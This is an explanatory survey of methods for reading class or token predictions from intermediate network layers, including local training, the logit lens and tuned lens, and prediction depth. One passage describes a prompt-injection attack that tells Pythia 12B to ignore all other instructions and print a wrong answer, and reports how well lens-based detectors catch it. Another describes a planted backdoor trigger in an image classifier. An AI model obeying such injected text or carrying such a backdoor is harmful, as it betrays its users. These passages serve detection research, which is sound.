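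A derivation in the paper's appendix shows that, in a simplified version without the sign function or the penalty, ŷ_l is exactly the least-squares prediction of the label from the layer's input. A linear head fitted to the output of the previous layer would give the same prediction, so at the first layer the "layer explanation" is a linear regression on the raw data. It shows what one can read from the layer's input and does not involve the layer's nonlinear step, which comes after z_l. The full version adds an error wherever the regression fails to reproduce the input's code. O'Shea and Rajendran warn that the reading may be uninformative if the layer fits its targets poorly.

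### Heart recordings and retinal scans

O'Shea and Rajendran tested Forward Projection on distinguishing heart attacks from normal recordings in ten-second electrocardiograms. It was 86.5% accurate, compared with 94.9% for backpropagation and 83.4% for a network with random hidden weights, where only the output layer was trained.

The network was convolutional, so it applied the same weights at every moment of the recording. The training target at every moment included the label of the whole recording, so the reading is a curve over time. At the sixth layer, each point on the curve depends on about 0.3 seconds of the signal. In three patients with heart attacks, the curves peaked at recognised signs, such as a raised or lowered ST segment (the stretch after the main spike of a heartbeat). In a healthy patient, the curves stayed near zero.

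For a numerical test, a doctor marked the diagnostically relevant parts of 15 heart-attack recordings. The researchers compared the sixth-layer curves with heat maps from Grad-CAM, a common method that uses gradients to estimate which parts of an input support a network's answer. They ran Grad-CAM on networks trained by backpropagation. They scored both methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen relevant moment scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The AUC was 0.61 for Forward Projection and 0.59 for Grad-CAM, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. Both are only slightly better than chance (0.5), and the difference between them is negligible. The test is also limited because it measures agreement with a doctor, and a network can reach a diagnosis from parts of the signal that a doctor would ignore.

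The retinal task was to distinguish healthy eyes from those with abnormal blood vessels behind the retina. After training on 100 scans per class, the networks produced heat maps with high values over fluid, fatty deposits and scar tissue in three patients, and low values in a healthy eye. Each map is an average over five networks, and these four examples are the only evidence for the maps.

In the paper's tests on eye scans, Forward Projection did better than backpropagation only when the training set was very small. With 10 training scans per class, its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.72 for backpropagation. With 50 per class, backpropagation scored higher, 0.94 against 0.91.

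### Hyperspherical Forward-Forward

*Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) removes the need to try every label separately. Each layer scales its output to length 1, so the output lies on a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions). The layer also learns a prototype vector of length 1 for each class. The score for a class is the dot product of the output and that class's prototype. For example, if the prototypes are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "lorry", an output of (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 for "cat" and 0.8 for "lorry", so the layer predicts "lorry".

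A layer can have several prototypes per class, in which case the score is a soft maximum of the similarities, but the main experiments use one prototype per class. The loss at each layer rewards a high score for the right class relative to the others, and gradients stay within the layer. The last layer gives the final answer after a single pass through the network, which made classification on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 about 40 times as fast as with the original algorithm.

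The paper reports the accuracy of each layer's predictions in VGG networks, a standard image architecture. They have 11 layers for the two CIFAR datasets and 16 for ImageNet:

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.73% | 19.55% | 3.32% |
| 2 | 75.14% | 40.34% | 6.51% |
| 3 | 82.33% | 52.53% | 10.38% |
| 4 | 83.26% | 53.41% | 11.34% |
| 5 | 83.82% | 54.25% | 14.22% |
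| 8 | 83.81% | 54.39% | 19.12% |
| 11 | 83.48% | 54.66% | 22.28% |
| 16 | – | – | 25.66% |

The fifth convolutional layer reaches 83.82% accuracy, which the paper rightly highlights as a sign that useful classification can happen well before the last layer. But the fifth layer isn't special, because the ninth has the same accuracy and the differences from the fifth layer onwards are smaller than the typical variation between training runs of a similar network (about 0.45 points). On CIFAR-100 the last layer is the most accurate, and on ImageNet accuracy is still rising at the end of the network.

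### Do the predictions explain these networks?

According to the paper, having a class prediction at every layer enables "fine-grained interpretability and diagnostics". One objection to adding prediction heads to an ordinary network is that a layer may mainly be doing something other than predicting the label. Local training answers this objection, because each layer learns only to predict the label. The accuracies are also directly useful for diagnosis. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, and any layers after the fifth are wasted.

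The intermediate prototypes are still side branches, so their scores do not affect the final answer, and later layers may use parts of the hidden state that the prototypes ignore. In the convolutional networks, each layer's branch also contains an extra convolution. Removing these convolutions from a three-layer network lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.2% to 74.0%, so a prediction read from a layer may partly reflect computation done in the branch.

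A class score also doesn't show which features of the image produced it. In one of the paper's examples, a network correctly labels red apples but classifies a picture containing a green apple as a pear at one layer. The paper treats this error and a heat map of the layer's activity as a view of the network's reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but the map shows at most where the layer responded. The colour, the outline or the background could have moved the output towards the "pear" prototype. Recolouring the apple and running the network again would help decide between them, but the paper reports no such experiment.

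Heat maps can show differences between layers. In *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), the second layer of a network responded more to the inside of the horizontal stroke in a 7, and the third more to its edges. The maps don't show how the layers combine these responses.

Even a complete explanation of a locally trained network might not apply to an ordinary one trained by backpropagation. Yao and colleagues point out that ordinary image networks tend to progress from simple visual cues to abstract categories, whereas Forward-Forward forces the early layers to recognise the categories directly.

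For example, suppose the task is to tell whether an odd number of four random bits are 1. A deep network could compute the XOR of the first two bits and the XOR of the last two, then combine the results. But the best linear head trained on both results with cross-entropy still gives a probability of 0.5 in every case, as with the raw bits in the earlier XOR example. A layer trained only through such a head therefore can't lower its loss by computing them. Backpropagation from later layers can train it to compute them, because a later layer needs both results to find the answer.

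Designers can also choose the order in which predictions appear. Yao and colleagues make the early layers' task easier by training them to distinguish broad groups of classes, and they train later layers to make finer distinctions. If such a network recognises an animal at layer 3 and a cat at layer 15, it does so because its designers chose that order.

### Accuracy and scale

Local methods come close to backpropagation on small image tasks but fall far behind on large ones. The table compares each method with the backpropagation result reported in the same paper.

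| Method | Task | Local learning | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Projection | Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| Forward Projection | Recognising gene promoters in DNA | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Forward Projection | CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Mono-Forward | CIFAR-100 | 63.3% | 70.4% |
| Hyperspherical Forward-Forward | CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Hyperspherical Forward-Forward | CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 55.2% |
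| Hyperspherical Forward-Forward | ImageNet | 25.7% | 71.6% |

The 17-layer network of Yao and colleagues does better on the CIFAR tasks, with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100. These results are better than those of a standard 20-layer ResNet trained by backpropagation, but worse than those of a wider ResNet with as many parameters as the 17-layer network. Less strictly local training has reached higher accuracy on ImageNet. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* cites a 2019 result of 58.1% on reduced images, from layers whose auxiliary classifiers used backpropagation internally.

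An experiment in the same paper shows that a network can have good features without having readable layers. It used a VGG network already trained on ImageNet by backpropagation. When the convolutional layers were frozen and only the last three layers were trained locally, accuracy was 66.0%, but the frozen layers had no trained prototypes and their predictions were at chance. When all the layers were trained locally from the same start, each one gave a usable prediction, but the final accuracy was 26.7%. On CIFAR-100, where the frozen features came from a different dataset, training every layer raised accuracy from 42.7% to 58.4%.

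## Reading the layers of a network trained only at its output

Most large language models have one output and one loss, both at the last layer. Getting a prediction from an earlier layer requires supplying a head after training. The simplest option is to apply the model's own output head to that layer.

### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its largest version represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers, passes the vector through 48 layers, and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, so the vectors at both ends of the network can be translated into words, and nostalgebraist wanted to know whether those in the middle can be too.

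The logit lens applies the last step of the model to any layer:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The unembedding matrix W_U gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, and norm is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The formula can be applied at earlier layers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so h_l would be the final state if every later layer added nothing.

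In one example, the text first explains that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter. It then continues with "Other times, when people say", and the model correctly predicts "plasma" again. At this second "say", the lens ranks "plasma" very low through the early and middle layers, and the word reaches the top only in the very last layers, even though the text is repeating itself. At the first "plasma", the model has to predict the next token, a comma, but "plasma" itself keeps an unusually high rank through the layers. This may be how the model keeps a rare word available for later positions to copy.

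Other predictions form more gradually. In the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the word after "model with 175" is "billion", but the lens shows "million" at some of the earlier layers and a comma at later ones. In GPT-2, the early layers usually gave nonsense or words of the right grammatical type. Later layers gave better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

The same post explains why this did not have to work. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but multiplying a middle vector by W_U would produce gibberish. Two tendencies make this less likely. A residual layer can easily leave its input as it is, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. Training also usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small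 changes over a single large one. For example, if the penalty for one change of size 4 is 16, the total penalty for four changes of size 1 is only 4. Neither tendency guarantees that a given model will be readable.

### When the coordinates differ

Training requires the last state to be readable by the final head, but an earlier state only has to be useful to the layers that follow. It can be in any coordinates those layers can use.

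Suppose a state has two coordinates and there is no normalisation. The final head uses the first coordinate as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "Rome". At a middle layer, the state is (0, 2) for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and (-2, 0) for one about the Colosseum. The later layers rotate these vectors by a quarter turn, into (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the model gives the right city a probability of 0.88 for each sentence. The logit lens, applied to the middle layer, gives "Rome" a probability of 0.88 for both sentences, so the layer seems not to distinguish them, although the two states are different.

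A reading can therefore be meaningless either because the layer lacks the information or because it holds the information in different coordinates, and the logit lens cannot distinguish the two cases.

This problem occurs in real models. By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the lens did not work on the GPT-Neo family, and had tried a version that keeps the model's last layer, softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_L(h_l))). Belrose and colleagues report that this helped only partly, and that the readings from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model made no sense before layer 21. They also found that the lens failed on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where in more than half the layers its top token was often the one the model had just read instead of a plausible next one.

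Even readings that look sensible can be biased towards certain words. Belrose and colleagues averaged, over a large amount of text, the probability that the lens gives each word, and compared this with the average for the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

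This kind of bias makes it risky to interpret a rising probability as a sign that the model is using new evidence. If the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% at layer 10 and the model's final average is 5%, you can predict the rise without seeing the sentence.

Belrose and colleagues traced part of the problem to a few coordinates that have very large variance at some layers but not at others. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Without these, the way the remaining coordinates vary together still changes gradually with depth, often with a sharper change at the final layer.

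Many models can be read without correction, at least in their later layers. Curth and colleagues ran their family puzzles through GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters and read the layers with the unmodified lens. In all of the models, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two steps. The first accounts for what the later layers would have added. Suppose that, in the two-city example, these layers add (3, 0) on every input. A middle state of (1, 2) then becomes (4, 2), and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88. The logit lens adds zero in place of the later layers, so it gives "Rome" a probability of 0.73. Replacing the zero with a learned vector b_l removes this error.

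The second step deals with the change of coordinates. A learned matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer. For the quarter turn in the earlier example, the matrix that sends (x, y) to (y, -x) would correct both readings. Together, the two steps give the tuned lens:

q_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, trained to minimise the average KL divergence of q_l from the model's final prediction. The model's own weights, including W_U, stay fixed. Reusing W_U also keeps the lens small. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix at each layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new matrix took longer and often gave worse predictions.

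They started with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, so the tuned lens was initially the same as the logit lens. They then trained it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total, using text held out of the model's own training where possible. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

The 2023 experiments covered GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia models, and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across these families, and much less bias. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) later measured the tuned lens's remaining error on the smallest GPT-2. The KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final prediction averaged 0.54 over the twelve layers and was about 0.04 at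 the last one.

A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, with a modest loss, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues also applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general text, this raised the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

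### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A fitted map can pick up patterns in a hidden state that the rest of the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the state (fixed combinations of its coordinates) that mattered most to the tuned lens. They first found the direction whose removal changed the lens's prediction the most, then the most important one at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's value along it with the average over many texts.

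They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden state, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final prediction changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

A second test compared the kind of change as well as its size. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the test replaced the state's values along the ten most important directions with values from another text, then checked whether the lens's and the model's predictions shifted towards the same words. The agreement was stronger at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat stronger for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

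These causal tests support the claim that the tuned lens reads parts of the state that the later layers use. They do not show whether the state already contains the predicted word or whether the fitted map supplies part of the prediction.

A strong reading also doesn't identify the best place to change a model's behaviour. Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses to look for toxic words in six types of component in a model with eight billion parameters, then altered each type to try to make the model's output less toxic. The ranking by toxicity seen through the lens and the ranking by reduction in the output's toxicity had a correlation of -0.43, which is weak evidence with only six items. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately) showed the least toxicity through the lens, yet altering them reduced the output's toxicity the most. The inputs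 to those blocks showed a lot of toxicity, but altering them made the output worse.

### Detecting malicious inputs

The sequence of predictions across layers can be useful even if the individual predicted words are hard to interpret. Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompt injection, an attack in which text in the input tells a model to disregard its instructions. They tested Pythia 12B on questions from nine tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

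For each prompt, they recorded the log probability that the tuned lens gave to every possible answer at every layer. They trained two standard outlier detectors on these sequences from normal prompts only, then tested the detectors on a mixture of normal and attacked prompts. The baseline measured how unusual the model's hidden state was at the middle layer, without using a lens. The table gives AUC scores (0.5 is chance) for six of the tasks, using whichever of the two detectors did better for each lens.

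| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state baseline | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

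The tuned lens was perfect or nearly so on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline was equally good on those five. The tuned lens clearly beat it only on ARC-Challenge. The attack evidently leaves a strong trace inside the model, and one can usually find it without translating anything into words. The experiment used only one form of attack, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect others.

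Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, including one with 70 billion parameters. On the five tasks where detection had been nearly perfect, the average AUC was 0.997. On ARC-Easy, the trained lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.80, and the logit lens scored 0.68.

### How much the correction matters

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) compared raw and fitted readings in a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the model's own head and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens. On these figures, the raw reading failed to recover most of what a linear lens could decode in those layers.

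He also applied both lenses to what each layer adds to the residual stream when the model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The raw lens showed related words such as "best" and "most" only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" was already among the words that layer 3 promoted, and layer 5 promoted "opposite". But Oskin took the raw readings at the final position in the sentence and the tuned ones at whichever position gave the most relevant words, so some of the six-layer difference may come from the choice of position.

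In the same model, the raw lens could decode the output of 38.7% of the feed-forward units he examined into a recognisable category of words. The share rose to 65.3% when he included units that either the raw or the tuned lens could decode. About 35% remained unreadable, so a blank reading through a tuned lens is still ambiguous. An affine map can correct a rotation or a constant offset, but it cannot recover information that a layer holds in a more complicated form, or a concept that has no word in the vocabulary.

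In some studies the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when open language models can explain closed ones. In a check on 100 prompts with yes-or-no questions, replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens did not noticeably change the results, although the check used only one training run.

Tuned lenses also need many more parameters for large models, because the size of A_l grows with the square of the model's width. Before 2026, researchers had used trained lenses only on models with up to 20 billion parameters. One full matrix per layer would require 33.8 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 405B. Pettyjohn and colleagues instead set A_l to the identity plus the product of two thin matrices, which reduced this to 266 million. They trained 482 such lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering six places in each layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, they ran only eight training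 steps, which showed that the method runs at that size but did not produce a finished lens.

Their tests on the smallest GPT-2 also show how much a reading can depend on the fit. They compared a standard tuned lens with one that arranged the same number of parameters differently. The two were almost equally close to the model's final predictions, with average KL divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but their top words agreed only 79% of the time. With a lens one-sixth the size, agreement averaged 70% and was 57% at the first layer. A single word read from an early layer is therefore weak evidence, even if the lens performs well on average.

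### Image models and encoder–decoder models

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a hidden state for each one. Most vision transformers also keep an extra state, called the class token, which the final head uses to classify the picture. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies that head to the class token at every layer to find where the correct class first becomes the top prediction.

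One can also apply the head to the patches, as *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) does. This gives a map of class scores across the picture at each layer. In most classifiers, training applies the head only to the class token, so the patches showing an elephant won't necessarily have the highest scores for "elephant".

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested the expectation on dozens of trained models. For each image, it compared the average score of the patches on the object with that of the background. In a standard classifier, ViT-B/16, the object scored higher in 98.4% of images. The figure was 6.4% when the same architecture was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. It was 2.0% for a version of CLIP, which learns to match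 images with captions.

Almost all the classifiers had accuracies above 88%, so poor classification does not explain the reversed maps. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that infinitely many sets of weights let a simple one-layer transformer carry out the best possible rule for a small classification task. Some of these sets give the object the higher score, and others the background. One therefore cannot infer from a model's architecture or accuracy whether its map will look sensible.

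Models that answer questions about pictures pass image patches through a language model, so the logit lens can translate the patches into words. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches showing a plate gave uninformative words in the early layers and "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

Encoder–decoder models, common in translation and speech recognition, need a different method. The encoder processes the whole input, and a separate decoder then writes the output while consulting the encoder's last layer. No residual stream connects the two, so the final head can't be applied directly to an encoder state. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, instead gave the decoder an earlier encoder layer to consult and let it write a complete answer. They asked Flan-T5-xl, a language model with 24 encoder layers, for the capital of Colombia:

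| Encoder layer | Decoder's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

The correct answer appears in the middle layers, disappears in later ones, and returns in the last layer. Across all 193 member states of the United Nations, some intermediate layers named more capital cities correctly than the last layer when the prompts used normal capitalization, but the last layer was always best when the prompts were in lower case.

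The decoder is itself a large network, and its fluency can make an encoder layer look more informative than it is. Langedijk and colleagues showed this with a small model trained to find values that make a logical formula true. Even when they fed the decoder random noise, it wrote variables and truth values in the correct order. About 29% of all correctly formatted answers happen to be right, and readings from the first two layers were right no more often. Readings from layers 3 and 4 did much better. For a formula requiring exactly one of "not d" and "not a" to be true, the reading from layer 3 made both variables false, as if each "not" had been processed separately. The reading from layer 4 gave a correct answer, with d true and a false.

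### Showing the readings to non-specialists

PatchLens, a browser tool by Lincroft and colleagues, shows logit-lens readings as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Clicking a cell lists its top words, and dragging it onto another prompt copies the hidden state there. The tool uses the raw lens because a tuned lens, or a Jacobian lens (which reads a state through its average effect on later outputs), has to be fitted separately to each model. The raw lens is also easier to explain, since it applies the model's own output step. However, its readings are less accurate in the middle layers.

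Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. One participant tested for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The participant was unsure how to draw general conclusions from this. Others wanted a way to test whether the model used what the lens displayed, which is why PatchLens includes the copying feature.

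The main study involved 61 people with no formal background in AI. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 32 of them to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Afterwards, the PatchLens group answered 7.4 of 13 questions correctly on average, and the other group 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so the study didn't establish which tool teaches better.

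However, 21 of the 32 people in the PatchLens group wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 instead of 8. They were more inclined to overestimate their understanding: on the same scale, their self-ratings averaged 4.8 percentage points above their test scores, while the other group's averaged 10.5 points below. Because both groups had to be able to answer the test questions, these covered how language models generate text in general, and did not test whether people understood what a word in the middle of the grid means.

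## What the sequence of predictions shows

The predictions from successive layers show when the final answer first appears, whether it stays, and what comes before it. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, where they measured how hard an image is to classify by the layer after which the answer stops changing.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, got each layer's prediction from a vote instead of a trained head. For a given picture, they found the 30 training pictures whose hidden states at that layer were closest to its own, and took their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. For example, if the votes at eight layers are ship, dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat and cat, and the network answers "cat", the prediction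 depth is 5. The "cat" at layer 3 doesn't count because the vote changed back to "dog" at layer 4.

They measured this in two convolutional networks and a plain network with seven hidden layers, on four datasets. The average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, roughly the order in which a person would rank their difficulty. Pictures with a low depth tended to be typical of their class, and those with a high depth were often confusing or mislabelled. Depths also agreed well between training runs.

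When Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random portions of the data, the networks nearly always agreed about pictures with a low depth. At high depths, the answer depended more on the training run. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. The networks consistently labelled birds in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes, and settled on that label at an early layer.

Networks also tended to learn low-depth pictures earlier in training. Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues later found that examples which took many training steps to learn also tended to get their final classification in later layers.

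In the 2021 paper, the full network classified 25% of a selected set of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but the vote at layer 4 was right for 98%. Much of this difference comes from how Baldock and colleagues selected the pictures, which had a low depth when they were in the training set and a high depth when they were held out. The first condition favours pictures whose early neighbours have the correct label, and the second favours those whose answer changes late. Finding such pictures requires knowing their labels, so the result doesn't provide a way to classify new pictures more accurately.

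A picture's prediction depth also depends on how the network was trained, not only on the picture. In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues changed the optimisation procedure and used a loss that does not reward confidence, and the votes became accurate on the training pictures only in the last layers.

### Overthinking in image networks

Prediction depth is based on agreement with the final answer, so it misses cases where an early layer is right and the last one is wrong. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) calls this destructive overthinking and distinguishes it from overthinking that is only wasteful.

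Researchers added six output heads to each of four convolutional architectures, at points where the network had done between 15% and 90% of its computation. On CIFAR-10, 95% of test pictures did not need the full network, because an earlier head had already predicted the right label. The figure was 81% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

To study the destructive form, they froze a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet and fitted only the heads. The network classified 59% of test pictures correctly. At least one of the seven outputs was right for 75% of the pictures, so early heads had the correct answer for 16 of the 41 percentage points of error. Across their experiments, at least one early head was right on up to half of the pictures a network got wrong.

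The 75% counts a picture as correct if any of seven attempts matches its label. The best single early head scored 59.3%, compared with 58.6% for the final output. In the other three architectures, with frozen weights, no early head was as accurate as the final output. The last layers therefore corrected at least about as many answers as they made wrong. Stopping once a head was confident enough, which doesn't require the label, raised the VGG-16 network's accuracy to at most 60.4%.

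Disagreement between the heads was a better warning of errors than the network's final confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up the distances between each early head's probabilities and the final ones. Only 5.5% of the network's errors had less disagreement than the average correct answer, while 24% had higher confidence than the average correct answer.

The heads also exposed a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. A small white square in the corner made a CIFAR-10 network classify an image as "dog". On pictures with the square, the fourth head was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the final output 12%. Here the late layers did replace correct predictions with wrong ones, because the attacker had trained them to. Stopping at a confident early head brought accuracy back to 84%.

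### Overthinking in language models

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the same pattern in 11 language models. Their prompts contained up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. In one version, they swapped the examples' labels consistently, for instance by labelling every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". They then used the logit lens to follow the model's accuracy on the new case, across 14 datasets.

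In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and swapped labels. The two accuracies then diverged at nearly the same layer on most datasets. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, examples with correct labels raised accuracy and examples with swapped labels lowered it.

The table shows accuracy with swapped labels when parts of the later layers contribute nothing. The standard errors are about 1.5 points.

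| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention had almost the same effect as removing the late layers entirely. The effect was weaker in GPT-2 XL, and in GPT-NeoX the differences were within the margin of error.

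This led Halawi and colleagues to examine the attention heads, which are separate units within the attention part of a layer and are unrelated to output heads. They suspected that some attention heads find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. They picked the five heads in GPT-J that best fit this description, using only a toy task with labels such as "sport" and "animal". Removing these five, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples on the 14 real datasets, and accuracy with correct examples hardly changed. On the toy task, the five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, while the difference was close to zero for random sets of five heads. The sequence of predictions helped the researchers decide where to look, and the removals gave causal evidence for part of the explanation.

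It is less clear that the later layers are making a mistake. The swapped examples define a consistent rule, and the final answer tends to follow it. Halawi and colleagues relabelled positive and negative reviews as "A" and "B", again with the labels swapped, to test whether the model was simply learning new names for the classes. The early layers then did no better than chance, though they had beaten chance with the original words. Their early advantage seems to come from the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative", which the examples override in later layers. Whether that counts as overthinking depends on whether the user wanted the usual meaning or the one in the prompt.

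The early readings also differ slightly from what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, because Halawi and colleagues corrected for each layer's preference for one label over another. In a task with two classes, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was higher than its median over the dataset.

Later studies found more examples of the pattern, with different causes. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to show it in BLOOM 560M and other models. On the longest stories in Curth and colleagues' family puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer. Its final top token was often a row of underscores, like a blank on a form. The researchers suspect that this was partly because they had not used the prompt format from the model's training. When underscores replace the answer in this way,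 the error comes from a formatting habit and need not involve faulty reasoning.

### Common words first

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) is the broadest study of prediction sequences in ordinary text. The researchers applied the published tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer.

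Gupta and colleagues grouped tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common, such as "the", make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia, these ten accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer and about a third at the output. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most common, later layers almost always replaced it. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", in which early layers predict common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

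Another measure was the layer at which the model's final choice of token first became its top prediction. In Pythia and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final choice if that choice was a function word or punctuation mark.

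Part of this difference follows from the first finding. If the lens ranks "the" first in many early readings, those readings will often match the model's final prediction when it is "the", whatever the early state contains. The researchers got a similar order when they used the layer after which a token kept its rank, so the difference doesn't depend only on brief early appearances. But the result is weak evidence that the early layers have computed that this sentence needs a determiner.

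A third comparison covered facts whose answers take several tokens, such as "New York City". For correct three-token answers in Pythia, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. This makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York". The first token of a longer answer also became the top prediction later than a one-token answer did (around layer 25 instead of 15). Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. However, when the models recalled a wrong fact, long answers did not need more layers than short ones.

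### Finding the options, then choosing

The pattern was clearer for questions with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues used four such tasks, including MMLU, where the answer is A, B, C or D, and a sentiment task, where it is "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four worked examples. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, then changed places with one another in the second half. Pythia somewhat favored A in the middle layers on MMLU, and on the sentiment task "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

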